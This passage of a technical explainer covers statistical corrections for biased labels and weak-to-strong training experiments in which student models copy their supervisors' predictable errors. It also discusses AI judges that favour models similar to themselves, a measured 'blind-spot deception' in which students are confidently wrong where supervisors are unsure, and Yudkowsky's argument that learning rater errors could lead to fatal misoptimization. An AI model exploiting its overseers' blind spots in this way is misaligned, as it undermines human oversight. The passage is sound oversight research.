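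Adding a suspected cue to the regression, as Bound and colleagues did, helps with that search. But the coefficients then no longer give the bias of a student without access to the cue, so the developer needs to run the regression both with and without the cue.

### Subtracting the error slope

Once the developer has an error slope, the simplest correction for a linear student is to subtract it:

corrected slope = slope from the labels − error slope

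The first slope comes from a large number of cheap labels and the second from the trusted cases. The corrected slope is unbiased if the trusted cases are representative, but it includes the uncertainty of both estimates. If σ² is the variance of the true outcome around its regression line, τ² that of the errors around theirs, N the number of cheap labels and n the number of trusted ones, its standard error is approximately

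√(τ² / (n · Var(X)) + (σ² + τ²) / (N · Var(X)))

The alternative is to discard the cheap labels and train on the trusted cases alone, which gives a standard error of √(σ² / (n · Var(X))). When cheap labels are plentiful, subtraction is therefore better if the errors scatter less than the true outcome does.

Suppose the length-biased supervisor also adds random noise with a variance of 0.25. With 10,000 of its labels and 200 trusted ones, the corrected slope on length has a standard error of 0.037. With the 200 trusted labels alone, the standard error would be 0.071, and it would take about 730 trusted labels to reduce it to 0.037.

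For the erratic supervisor, whose noise has a variance of 1, the correction gives a standard error of 0.072, no better than the trusted labels alone. The developer can improve on this by multiplying every cheap label by a weight λ between 0 and 1 before computing both slopes. Setting λ = 1 gives the full correction, and λ = 0 ignores the cheap labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that an estimate of this kind is unbiased for any fixed λ, even when the labeller is biased, and that with a suitable λ it is at least as precise as an estimate from the trusted labels alone. With λ = 0.5, the erratic supervisor's labels reduce the standard error to about 0.05.

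### Prediction-powered inference

Subtracting the error slope is a special case of a method by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. The general procedure is to compute the desired quantity as if the cheap labels were true, use the trusted cases to estimate how far the errors shift it, and adjust for the shift. For an average, the adjustment is simply the average error:

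estimated average outcome = average of the cheap labels − average error on the trusted cases

The method also works for logistic regression and quantiles, where even random errors would otherwise distort the estimates. It requires no assumption about how the labeller makes mistakes. The trusted and untrusted cases must come from the same distribution, although Angelopoulos and colleagues give versions that allow some kinds of difference between the two distributions.

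The method was tested in several sciences by hiding most of the correct answers in existing datasets. In each application, treating the predictions as true gave a confidence interval that missed the correct value. The table shows how many trusted labels were needed to establish results such as the loss of some of the Amazon forest.

| Application | With predictions and correction | With trusted labels alone |
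|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | 316 | 799 |
| Spiral galaxies | 189 | 449 |
| Gene expression | 764 | 900 |
| Deforestation in the Amazon | 21 | 35 |
| Health insurance | 5,569 | 6,653 |
| Income | 177 | 282 |

The savings range from about 15% to 60%, depending on how closely the cheap labels follow the truth. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of trusted labels needed to reach a chosen power. If the cheap labels contain no information, the formulas reduce to the usual ones.

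The trusted cases must also be new to the labeller. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) notes that poor predictions only fail to improve precision, but that the guarantee requires predictions made independently of the data used for the correction. If a developer trains a model supervisor on the trusted cases and then measures its errors on them, the errors will look too small and the correction will be too small.

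### Correcting the labels themselves

These methods correct a coefficient or an average. A neural network has no single coefficient to correct, so its developer needs better labels. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Naoki Egami and colleagues, 2023) introduced design-based supervised learning, which constructs such labels for researchers who use language models to label texts.

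The researcher checks each case with a known probability π and trains a model to predict the trusted label from the cheap labels and other information. For a case with prediction g and true outcome Y, the corrected label is

- g if nobody has checked the case, and
- g + (Y − g) / π if somebody has.

Suppose a program has eight bugs, the prediction is seven, and the firm checks one program in ten. The corrected label is 7 if the firm does not check this program and 7 + 1/0.1 = 17 if it does. Neither is right, but their average is

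0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 17 = 8

and the same calculation works for every program, however bad its prediction. The prediction for a case must come from a model that has not trained on that case, which researchers ensure by splitting the data into parts.

The method thus converts predictable error into random error, which averages out when a student is trained with squared loss on enough data. In practice, the added noise is a serious problem. The program's corrected label has an error variance of 9, although the prediction was off by only one bug. A flexible student could also memorize the few extreme labels, so the method suits regressions and other small models better than large networks.

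Across 18 text-classification tasks, the method gave estimates with low bias, and its confidence intervals contained the right value about as often as they should. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* warns that the results can be sensitive to mistakes in the trusted labels, which exist even in competition test sets.

### Training the labeller to make harmless errors

If the supervisor is a model that the developer can retrain, another option is to retrain it to make different errors. Sanford and colleagues do this with a model used to study how roads affect forests. The model estimates forest cover from satellite data, and researchers then regress its estimates on the presence of a road. If the model overestimates forest cover far from roads and underestimates it near them, roads will appear to destroy more forest than they do.

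Their method adds an adversary, a second model that tries to predict the labeller's errors from the road variable. The two models train together. The adversary minimizes its own loss, while the labeller minimizes

(its own prediction loss) − α · (the adversary's loss)

so it benefits from making errors that the road variable cannot predict. A simpler version penalizes the covariance between the errors and the road variable directly. The weight α needs care, because a low value leaves the bias in place and a high one encourages the labeller to add noise. Sanford and colleagues choose it by comparing bias and accuracy on labelled cases that the model has not trained on.

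They tested this on 20,621 points in West Africa, where people had judged forest cover from high-resolution images. In the first experiment they simulated the roads, so that they knew the right answer:

1. They drew 20,000 values of a geographic variable that stands for something like the steepness of the land.
2. They placed roads more often where this variable was low.
3. They gave each location the forest cover and satellite data of a randomly chosen real point, so the true effect of roads on forest was zero.
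4. Where the variable was above zero, they replaced the satellite data with data from a point with more forest, but left the true forest cover unchanged.

The labeller therefore overestimated forest in places where roads were rare. The ordinary version produced a significant but spurious negative effect of roads. The bias was only 0.025, and a researcher would need more than 2,500 labelled points to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

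With 10,000 labelled points, subtracting the error slope and adversarial training both gave estimates centred on zero, and adversarial training did so without access to the geographic variable that caused the bias. With fewer labelled points, the adversarial estimates varied much more and subtraction worked better. Sanford and colleagues attribute this to the simulation, in which the satellite data contained no trace of that variable, so the adversarial labeller could balance its errors only by becoming less accurate.

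In the second experiment they estimated how forest cover changes with distance from the nearest real road. The ordinary labeller exaggerated the relationship. Both methods recovered the estimate that the human labels gave, and this time the adversarial method was more precise. Each labeller's errors averaged zero overall, but when they divided the points into ten groups by distance, only the ordinary labeller's errors rose or fell steadily with distance.

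Raising α from 0 to 1 quickly removed the bias. It also made a simple labeller less accurate, as expected, but made a deep neural network more accurate, perhaps because the penalty reduced overfitting.

However, the method is unstable, and a single training run does not always work. The adversarial estimate was usually closer to the truth than the ordinary one, but sometimes the ordinary labeller or the human labels alone gave the best result. A developer who tries the method should train several times and run the error regression on fresh trusted cases after each attempt. The form of the adversary also matters, because a linear adversary removes only the error slope and so does not fully protect a flexible student.

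### Several labellers and no trusted labels

Trusted labels are sometimes too expensive or impossible to obtain, but labels from a third or fourth language model cost very little. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) shows that labels from three imperfect labellers can replace trusted labels if the labellers' errors are independent of one another given the truth and observed features, such as the length and difficulty of a text.

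Among cases with the same features, three labellers giving yes-or-no labels can produce eight patterns of answers. The shares of these patterns add up to one, so the data provide seven independent numbers. If the labellers err independently, there are also seven unknowns, namely the true share of yes cases and two error rates for each labeller. Two labellers would provide only three numbers for five unknowns. With three labellers, the seven equations have two solutions, which differ only in that yes and no are exchanged. Assuming that one particular labeller does better than chance selects the right solution.

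The error rates then make it possible to undo the misclassification. With a0 and a1 as before, the researcher replaces each label L with

(L − a0) / (1 − a0 − a1)

If a0 is 0.1 and a1 is 0.2, a yes becomes 1.29 and a no becomes −0.14. These values average 1 when the truth is yes and 0 when it is no. Egami and Shin combine the values from different labellers so that small mistakes in the estimated error rates affect the result less.

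They compared this method with a majority vote in a simulation based on 12,973 political advertisements. With three labellers, the majority vote overstated a true coefficient of 1.31 by 0.19, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value less than 2% of the time. The new method was off by 0.002, and its intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Even with fifteen labellers, the majority vote's intervals missed the true value in nearly half of the simulations.

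The errors in that simulation were independent by construction. Egami and Shin also tested the method on real labels from three language models for 1,412 complaints about Chinese officials, using the labels as a regressor. The method's intervals contained the benchmark from expert labels 86% of the time, compared with 15 to 57% when each model's labels were used alone. Design-based supervised learning, which used 500 expert labels, reached 98%.

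The independence assumption allows labellers to share a bias if the observed features capture its cause. If all three labellers favour long answers and length is an observed feature, the method estimates separate error rates at each length and corrects for them. But if all three react to a confident tone that the features do not capture, they will agree more often than independent labellers would, and the method will treat part of that agreement as evidence of the truth. *CARE* (2026) makes the same point about methods for combining the scores of language-model judges. Most such methods assume that quality is the only shared influence on the scores, and any other shared influence biases the result.

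Language models do share many errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine of them on 1,000 items and found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of any two. Nine judges with this correlation provide as much independent information as

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

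Egami and Shin therefore recommend labellers from different model families, varied prompts, and human labellers who have not seen the models' answers. With four or more labellers, a developer can also test the assumption, since four yes-or-no labels provide 15 numbers for nine unknowns. If different sets of three labellers give clearly different estimates, the assumption is wrong. Similar estimates do not prove the assumption right, because a bias shared by all the labellers can affect every set equally. If the assumption is in serious doubt, Egami and Shin advise collecting some trusted labels.

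A developer who knows only roughly how accurate the labellers are can estimate a range instead of a single value. For example, if a labeller answers yes in 30% of cases and is wrong in at most 10% of cases, the true share of yes cases lies between 20% and 40%, whatever the pattern of its errors. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) derives such bounds for shares and regression coefficients from outside information about accuracy, without assuming independence. The ranges may be too wide to support a decision, but they show how much a narrower estimate depends on the independence assumption.

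### When the trusted labels share the error

Trusted labels can be wrong too. If a trusted label is Y + u, where u is its error, the developer measures e − u instead of e, so the measured slope is the slope of the supervisor's error minus the slope of the trusted labels' error. Suppose the supervisor adds 0.5 points per standard deviation of length, and the experts who supply the trusted labels add 0.3. The measured slope is then 0.2, and the corrected student still adds 0.3 points per standard deviation. If the experts shared the whole bias, the measured slope would be zero and the supervisor would appear to have no length bias.

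Random errors in numerical trusted labels only make the error slope less precise. Bound and Krueger note that their estimate of the reliability of survey answers is likewise still valid if the payroll records contain purely random errors. This does not hold for yes-or-no labels, because their errors always depend on the truth.

Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, simulated how much such errors can bias estimates. Each simulation had 50,000 cases with yes-or-no outcomes and an automatic labeller. Two human coders checked 10% of the cases, and some cases were hard for both the coders and the automatic labeller. The true coefficient was 1. Design-based supervised learning with the coders' majority vote as the trusted label underestimated it, as did using the automatic labels or one coder's labels directly. Across these methods and three levels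 of difficulty, the bias ranged from −0.41 to −0.85, and no 95% confidence interval contained the true value. The majority vote failed because both coders tended to be wrong on the same hard cases.

Their remedy is to have an expert judge a random sample of the cases that the coders have checked. They use the expert's labels to correct for the coders' errors, then use the corrected results to correct for the automatic labeller's errors. This eliminated the bias. It also reduced the typical error of the estimates by 10 to 17% compared with using the expert's labels alone, except in the hardest setting, where the coders' labels added almost nothing.

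Many projects send an expert only the cases on which the coders disagree, so the expert can't find the mistakes that the coders share. Chew and Williams suggest that the expert should see disagreements more often but must also see some cases on which the coders agree. This method can't correct the expert's own errors, and the results were biased when the simulated expert was biased.

To find a bias that the supervisor and the expert share, the developer needs a different kind of evidence. For example, the software firm could count the bugs that appear when people use the programs, instead of asking a second reviewer to read the same code and comments. Such evidence is often available only for some cases, which may not be typical. If nobody can check the hardest cases, the developer has to assume that the error slope is the same for them as for the easier ones, and the earnings study shows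 how such an assumption can fail.

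## What weak-to-strong experiments show about predictable and random errors

If a student learns only the predictable part of its supervisor's error, two sets of labels with the same accuracy can produce very different students. Weak-to-strong experiments can test this because the experimenters know the correct answers and can choose which labels to make wrong. Burns and colleagues ran such tests in 2023 with students from the GPT-4 family. Those models are several generations old, but the design is still useful because it separates the effect of the number of errors from the effect of their pattern.

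### Equally accurate labels

The simplest test uses SciQ, a set of science exam questions in yes-or-no form. Burns and colleagues ran the questions through a medium-sized language model and recorded its internal state for each one as a list of numbers, or features. The supervisors and students were linear probes, which are logistic regressions on these features. Each supervisor used only the first few features, while its student could use those and more. A student can therefore copy every label by using its supervisor's weights and giving the extra features no weight. The supervisors trained on 10,000 questions with correct answers and then labelled another 13,000 for the students.

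For comparison, a second set of labels was equally accurate, but its errors were random flips of the correct answer. A third set had both kinds of error, with random flips added to the labels of a supervisor with 300 features.

| Source of the errors | What the student can predict | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor uses part of the student's features | All of the errors | Student is hardly more accurate than its supervisor |
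| Random flips | None of the errors | Student is much more accurate than its labels |
| Supervisor with 300 features, plus random flips | The supervisor's own mistakes, but not the flips | Student is about as accurate as the supervisor was before the flips |

For yes-or-no labels, random flips are the closest equivalent to classical error. They occur at the same rate for all inputs, so a cutoff of 0.5 still gives the right answer. The errors of a supervisor with fewer features are differential, because they depend on features the student can see. The labels then contain no direct evidence about the extra features, so the student ends up like the one that learned slopes of (1, 0) from a supervisor who saw only X1.

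With the combined errors, the student dropped the random part and kept the predictable part, as the equation for the average label implies. PGR would not show this. Suppose the original supervisor is right 80% of the time and the experimenter then flips 20% of its labels at random, which leaves 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them right. A student that recovers the supervisor's original answers is right 80% of the time. If the ceiling is 90%, its PGR relative to the flipped labels is (80 − 68)/(90 − 68), or about 0.55, even though it has copied all of the supervisor's own mistakes.

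### Flipping chosen labels

In another experiment, Burns and colleagues took the correct answers to several language tasks and flipped just enough of them to match a weak model's accuracy. They varied which answers they flipped.

| Flipped labels | Kind of error |
|---|---|
| Random cases | Non-differential |
| The longest prompts | Differential and easy to predict |
| The shortest prompts | Differential and easy to predict |
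| Cases on which the ceiling model is least confident | Differential, but only where the student knows little |
| Cases that the ceiling model gets right with the most confidence | Differential, and where the student knows most |

The ceiling model is the larger model trained on correct labels. Performance gap recovered (PGR) varied widely between the label sets, even though all were equally accurate.

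Students trained on labels from a real weak model often improved at first and then began to learn the supervisor's errors. When the longest prompts had the wrong labels, students learned the errors much faster. When labels were flipped at random, students often kept improving throughout training.

In the length experiment, regressing the error on length alone can miss errors that the student learns to copy. Suppose half of the correct answers are yes at every prompt length. Flipping the labels of long prompts then changes as many answers from no to yes as from yes to no, so the average error is zero at every length and the regression has a slope of zero. But the student can also read the question. If it would otherwise give yes a probability of 0.9 on a long prompt, the average label for such prompts is 0.1, so it learns to reverse its answer whenever the prompt is long. The developer can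 detect this with a regression that uses length to predict whether the supervisor is wrong, or with a flexible model of the error that takes the whole prompt as input.

The two sets based on confidence differ in how much accuracy a student should lose by copying them. If the best available prediction for a group of cases is a 55% chance of yes, flipping their labels lowers the accuracy of a student that follows them from 55% to 45%. If the best prediction is 99%, accuracy falls from 99% to 1%. A supervisor who fails only on cases that are hard for everyone therefore does less harm than one who makes as many mistakes on cases the student could have judged easily.

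### Putting the supervisor's answer in the input

Burns and colleagues ran the most direct test of the advice to withhold cues. They added to every prompt a sentence stating the weak supervisor's answer and asking what the student thought. The supervisor's labels, including the mistaken ones, stayed the same, but the student could now copy them without judging the question.

| Training method | Average PGR on the original prompts | Average PGR with the supervisor's answer in the prompt |
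|---|---|---|
| Plain training on the weak labels | About 0.2 | 0.002 |
| With a confidence loss | About 0.8 | 0.046 |

The confidence loss is an extra term in the training loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the labels. On the original tasks, it worked best when the student was much larger than the supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, but with small students it did slightly worse than plain training. When the prompt included the supervisor's answer, the confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but the average gain was small and uncertain.

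This case is extreme, since few developers would give the student the label. Weaker versions can occur by accident, for example if a dataset contains the reviewer's notes or a file name that records the verdict.

### Signs that a student has copied errors

A developer seldom controls which labels are wrong, and so has to look for copied errors in the trained student. The main measure is agreement, the share of new cases on which the student and the supervisor give the same answer. Let w be the supervisor's accuracy, r the share of its correct answers that the student shares, and m the share of its mistakes that the student repeats. For yes-or-no questions,

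agreement = w · r + (1 − w) · m

student accuracy = w · r + (1 − w) · (1 − m)

As in the co-training check, when a student agrees with its supervisor more often than the supervisor is right, it is a sign that the student shares some of the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues often found this level of agreement under plain training, on language tasks, chess puzzles and a task that used human preferences between chatbot replies.

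Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

agreement − student accuracy = (1 − w) · (2m − 1)

so a student agrees with its supervisor more often than it is right exactly when it repeats more than half of the supervisor's mistakes. In a handful of settings, the confidence loss brought agreement below the student's accuracy. Those students fitted the truth better than they fitted their own training labels.

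The most informative of these numbers is m, but the developer needs trusted labels to calculate it. A high m also doesn't prove that the student copied the supervisor's mistakes, because some questions are hard for every model. A student trained on correct labels would make many of the same mistakes, and the share of the supervisor's mistakes that it makes is a fair baseline for m.

The student's accuracy during training is another sign that it learns a general pattern in the supervisor's mistakes. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy against the truth often rose and then fell well before it had seen all the training data once, so it could not have been memorizing individual labels from repeated viewing. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated weak-to-strong training with open models, concludes that the method depends on the student not being too good at reducing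 its training loss.

Stopping training at the right moment can avoid part of this damage. Burns and colleagues compared the end of training with the point when accuracy against the truth was highest.

| Task | Comparison | Gain in PGR from stopping at the best true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot preferences | End of training | About 0.05 |
| Language tasks | End of training | About 0.15 |
| Language tasks | Stopping by fit to weak labels | About 0.10 |

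Using weak labels to choose when to stop training recovers only about a third of the possible gain from early stopping on the language tasks, because the held-out weak labels contain the same predictable errors as the training labels. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, the remaining benefit of using the true labels to choose when to stop was about 0.15 under plain training and 0.05 with the confidence loss. This suggests that the confidence loss prevents much of the same damage as early stopping.

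Burns and colleagues call it cheating to use correct labels to decide when to stop training, since they aimed to do without such labels. A developer who has trusted labels can legitimately use them this way, and does not need many. Suppose that on 10% of cases one version of a student is right and the other is wrong, and that the later version is five percentage points less accurate overall. The standard error of the difference in accuracy on n trusted cases is approximately √(0.10 / n), so about 310 cases give an 80% chance of detecting the decline.

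A student that has copied errors may also still contain what is needed to undo them. On a selection of language tasks, Burns and colleagues compared three ways of using correct labels:

- A linear probe on the original model was right 72% of the time.
- Training the whole model on correct labels gave 82%.
- Training the whole model on weak labels, and then fitting a linear probe with correct ones, gave 78%.

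The last method also clearly beat the answers the model gave after training on weak labels alone. Training on those labels had thus made the truth easier to read from the model's internal state, even though the model's answers repeated some of the labels' errors.

### Larger students copied fewer errors

Burns and colleagues found that, for a given supervisor, larger students agreed with the supervisor less, and agreement fell most steeply on the cases the supervisor got wrong. This held even though the students were trained to imitate the supervisor's labels without early stopping. One might have expected larger students to copy more of the supervisor's mistakes, because they have more capacity to represent them.

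Part of the decline occurs because a larger model makes fewer mistakes of its own, so it shares fewer with any supervisor, whether or not it copies. When the two models are almost the same size, they also give nearly the same answers because the same questions are difficult for both. The trend in m therefore overstates how much better larger students avoid copying the supervisor's errors, but it does show that they did not repeat a growing share of those errors in these tasks.

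PGR did not always rise with student size either. On chess puzzles, it fell as the student grew and the supervisor stayed the same. It helped to train a model of intermediate size on the weak labels, use that model to label puzzles for a larger one, and repeat. The same procedure brought only small gains on language tasks and none on chatbot preferences.

Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic about superhuman models. Their students had never been trained to predict a small language model's outputs, whereas future models will have learned from vast amounts of human writing and will probably be very good at predicting human judgements. Copying a human supervisor may therefore be much easier than copying a small model.

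The other reason is that the students had probably seen similar questions, with good answers, in the text they first trained on. A superhuman model might have to apply knowledge that no text contains. As a partial check, Burns and colleagues used an old image classifier that was 56.6% accurate to supervise two vision models that had learned from images without any labels. The students reached 60.7% and 64.2%, with PGRs of 0.58 and 0.42. Weak-to-strong gains do not require a student that has seen labelled examples before. The check does not address the worry about human errors, because the supervisor was again a model.

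### Similar supervisors and students

If copying depends on how well the student predicts its supervisor's errors, a student that already makes mistakes similar to its supervisor's should gain less from the labels. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested this with open models. The researchers paired four supervisors of one to three billion parameters with three students of seven to nine billion, making 12 pairs, and trained each pair on 15 language tasks with a version of the confidence loss.

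Before training, they measured how similar each pair's mistakes were. Raw agreement is unsuitable for this because accurate models agree often by chance. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, are both right or both wrong in 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of cases. Their measure therefore has the form

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

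If the two models in fact agree on 91% of yes-or-no cases, the similarity is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. The full version, CAPA, also uses the probabilities the models assign to each answer and distinguishes between different wrong answers when there are more than two options.

Student models gained more accuracy on tasks where they were less similar to their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.85. Most of this correlation reflects differences in accuracy between the two models. With the accuracy gap held constant, the correlation was −0.35, a modest effect that is unlikely to be due to chance. Similarity accounted for about 12% of the remaining variation in gains. Goel and colleagues note that this does not show causation, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also changing its abilities.

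The average accuracies show how much room the students had left.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before weak-to-strong training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |
| Combined knowledge of the supervisor and the student trained on correct labels | 89.2% |

The last row is higher than the usual ceiling because the supervisors had some information that the larger models lacked. Goel and colleagues divided the test cases by whether the supervisor and the ceiling model were each right, to measure what the students gained from each source.

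Where the supervisor was wrong and the ceiling model was right, the student trained on weak labels was right 71.9% of the time. On yes-or-no questions, this means it repeated about 28% of the supervisor's mistakes that the same model could have avoided with correct labels. This measures copying better than m does, because it leaves out questions that the larger model gets wrong anyway. Where the supervisor was right and the ceiling model was wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time, so it also learned some correct answers from the supervisor that it had not learned from correct labels. A training method that made students ignore their supervisors would lose those correct answers.

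As models improve, it may become harder to find a supervisor that makes different mistakes from the student. Goel and colleagues grouped 130 language models by accuracy and compared those from different developers within each group. The more capable models made more similar mistakes. This is compatible with the finding that larger students copy their supervisor less, because Burns and colleagues kept the supervisor fixed and widened the gap in ability, while Goel and colleagues compared models of about equal ability. A developer who replaces both the supervisor and the student with better models could keep the same gap and still find their errors harder to separate.

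A judge's errors can also depend on how similar it is to the model it judges. Goel and colleagues asked language models to judge other models' answers without access to the correct ones. A large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers to be correct, but only 67% of a large Llama model's, even though the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even with accuracy held constant. This is differential error, and a student that can recognize which kind of model wrote an answer could learn it.

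### Confident errors where the supervisor was unsure

A student can be confidently wrong where its supervisor is near 50–50. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) calls this blind-spot deception, although its measure does not test for intent. The measure is the share of the student's errors in which the student scores the reply that people preferred below 0.25 and the supervisor scores it between 0.25 and 0.75.

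The experiments used Llama models and two datasets of human preferences between chatbot replies. The supervisor and the student each learned either by imitating preferred replies or by reinforcement learning, which gives eight combinations of supervisor method, student method and dataset. The share of blind-spot errors ranged from 0.2% to 45.7%.

| Quantity | Rank correlation with the share of blind-spot errors |
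|---|---|
| Variance of the student's scores | 0.929 |
| Upper bound on the student's overall error | 0.833 |
| Covariance of the student's and supervisor's scores | 0.595 |

With only eight combinations, the correlation for covariance is not statistically significant. The correlation for variance is still 0.893 when the most extreme combination is left out. Osooli and colleagues suggest that a wide spread in the student's scores could be an early warning, but they call the evidence exploratory.

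Some of the correlation with variance is nearly automatic, because a score can fall below 0.25 only if the scores are spread out. One combination with few blind-spot errors had a variance of 0.014, or a standard deviation of 0.12. If its scores centre on 0.5, a score of 0.25 is about two standard deviations below the centre. The combination with the most blind-spot errors had a standard deviation of 0.30, so scores below 0.25 would be common whatever their cause.

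Variance also does not explain one of the comparisons. On one dataset, students trained by reinforcement learning had more blind-spot errors when their supervisors had learned by imitation (16.2%) than when the supervisors had also learned by reinforcement learning (7.3%), although their scores varied less. The rate of blind-spot errors therefore also depends on which cases the supervisor is unsure about.

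The error slope that biases a regression depends on the covariance between the inputs and the supervisor's error. The table instead reports the covariance between the student's and the supervisor's scores, which can be high because both are right. A low covariance between their scores is no evidence that the labels were harmless.

These errors may come partly from converting the supervisor's scores into verdicts, because a slight preference then produces the same label as complete certainty.

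### The dispute over human errors

All the supervisors in these experiments were models or artificial rules. Whether the results extend to people depends on how predictable human mistakes are. In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best predictor of their answers also predicts those errors. On his account, a system that learns perfectly from human feedback would acquire a distorted version of what people want, and he expects it to be fatal if a powerful system then maximizes that version. In measurement-error terms, the claim about learning is that the average human error varies with the student's inputs in a way simple enough for the student to learn.

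One reply is that neural networks tolerate very bad labels. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained image classifiers on data in which wrong labels far outnumbered correct ones. On handwritten digits, networks still performed well when there were twenty random labels for every correct one. This is less surprising given that the correct digit was still the most common label. Random labels are spread over ten digits, so on average two of the twenty are right by chance. The correct digit therefore gets 3 of every 21 labels, while each wrong digit gets 2.

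This tolerance ends when a wrong answer becomes as common as the right one. When Rolnick and colleagues concentrated the errors on one wrong digit, accuracy stayed near 90% as long as the correct digit was slightly more common, and fell to about 50% when the two were equally common. Yudkowsky worries about errors that most raters make on the same kind of case. The wrong answer is then the most common label, so a student that fits the labels well will give it.

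An error in a minority of the labels can still matter if the developer uses the student's probabilities. If 20% of the images of the digit 1 in a dataset are labeled 7, a well-trained student shown a 1 gives 7 a probability of about 0.2. Taking the most probable answer removes the error, but sampling answers in proportion to their probabilities reproduces it about 20% of the time.

A second reply, based on the weak-to-strong results, is that a perfect predictor would copy human errors, but real training does not produce perfect predictors. Training starts from a model that already knows a lot, runs for a limited time, and can stop early. In the experiments, the small models that served as supervisors made systematic errors, but their students still outperformed them, and larger students repeated fewer of the errors.

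Defenders of Yudkowsky's argument reply that copied errors were still the largest problem in those experiments. Reading roughly from the charts of Burns and colleagues, the supervisor was right about 60% of the time, and a mid-sized student agreed with about 90% of its correct answers and 70% of its mistakes. On those figures, the student is wrong in 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 34% of all cases, including the 28% of all cases in which it gives the supervisor's wrong answer.

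That calculation treats every shared mistake as a copied one, which would be right only if the student, given correct labels, would have answered all of those questions correctly. A more relevant kind of figure comes from the experiments of Goel and colleagues, in which students repeated 28% of avoidable mistakes. Those experiments used different models and a training method designed to reduce copying, so their figure can't correct the estimate directly. It does suggest that a good part of the 28 points may come from questions that are hard for both models.

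The tests with controlled errors support Yudkowsky's side better than this calculation does. When Burns and colleagues made the supervisor's errors easy to predict, students learned them quickly, and when they put the supervisor's answer in the prompt, almost all the benefit of a stronger student disappeared. The weak-to-strong gains on ordinary tasks therefore depend on the errors being hard for the student to predict. If raters prefer long, confident or flattering answers, a model trained on a large part of what people have written may learn those preferences more easily than the truth about a difficult question.

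Experiments with weak models as supervisors cannot settle whether a strong model would learn to repeat human errors. Burns and colleagues suggest having third graders label questions for a strong model, so that the errors would be human and the correct answers known. Later studies do not fill this gap. Goel and colleagues used students of at most nine billion parameters, Osooli and colleagues used Llama models, and both used labels from other models. A developer with trusted labels can run a smaller version of the test on their own raters. The developer would select questions that most raters get wrong, train one copy of the student on the raters' labels and another on the trusted labels, and compare how often each copy gives the raters' wrong answer on questions that neither has seen.

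## Why a student may not learn errors that its inputs could predict

In most weak-to-strong experiments, the student and supervisor receive the same text, so a flexible student with unlimited data and training would copy the supervisor exactly. The actual students did not, and larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors. An error can therefore act as noise in training even when the inputs determine it. How far a developer can rely on this depends on why it happens.

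### Inputs and features

Suppose the software firm's reviewer is a small model that counts one bug too many when a program has an even number of characters and one too few when the number is odd. A student that reads the whole program could count the characters, so its inputs predict every error. But suppose the student reduces each program to a few features (numbers computed from the inputs), such as the length in lines and the number of late changes. Among programs with the same feature values, about half have an even number of characters, so the errors average out and the student learns the right coefficients.

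In general, a student won't learn the supervisor's errors if they are mean-independent of the features it uses, even if other features of the inputs predict them. A student may also fail to learn errors because it has too little data or training time. For example, if the errors depend on whether the number of characters is even, a student that could compute this might still need many labels to discover that it matters, and until then the errors act as noise.

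The developer of a neural network cannot list its features in this way. Most theory avoids the problem by assuming that pretraining has fixed the features and that fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) changes only their weights. The student is then a linear regression with very many regressors. This approximation is reasonable for much fine-tuning, but not all of it.

### Errors from the supervisor's training sample

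In *Discrepancies are Virtue*, Dong and colleagues use this approximation to calculate how much of a supervisor's error a student inherits. The supervisor is a linear regression on d_w independent features. It learns from n cases whose recorded outcomes are the truth plus random noise, and then labels N new cases. The student is a linear regression on its own d_s features, trained on those N labels.

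Because the n recorded outcomes are noisy, the supervisor gets each of its d_w coefficients slightly wrong. In units of the noise variance, its average squared error is about d_w/n. The student's error depends on the overlap between the two sets of features. If the supervisor uses features 1 to 100 and the student uses features 91 to 110, the overlap is 10. Features that are only partly aligned count as fractions. The student's average squared error is then approximately

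overlap/n + (d_s/N) · (d_w − overlap)/n

The first term comes from the shared features. The student cannot distinguish the supervisor's mistaken coefficients on these features from real effects, so it copies them however many labels it gets. The supervisor's mistakes on its other features are unrelated to the student's features, so they act as random label noise with variance (d_w − overlap)/n. A regression with d_s coefficients and N labels reduces this variance to d_s/N of its original size.

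Take d_w = 100, d_s = 20, n = 1,000 and N = 10,000.

| Squared error, in units of the noise variance | Overlap 10 | Overlap 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Student, from shared features | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| Student, from the supervisor's other features | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Student, total | 0.010 | 0.020 |

The exact formulas have n − d_w − 1 in place of n, which raises all these figures by about 11% and leaves their ratios unchanged. With an overlap of 20, the supervisor has all of the student's features, but the student's error is still only a fifth of the supervisor's because the supervisor's other 80 features contributed only noise and the student doesn't have them.

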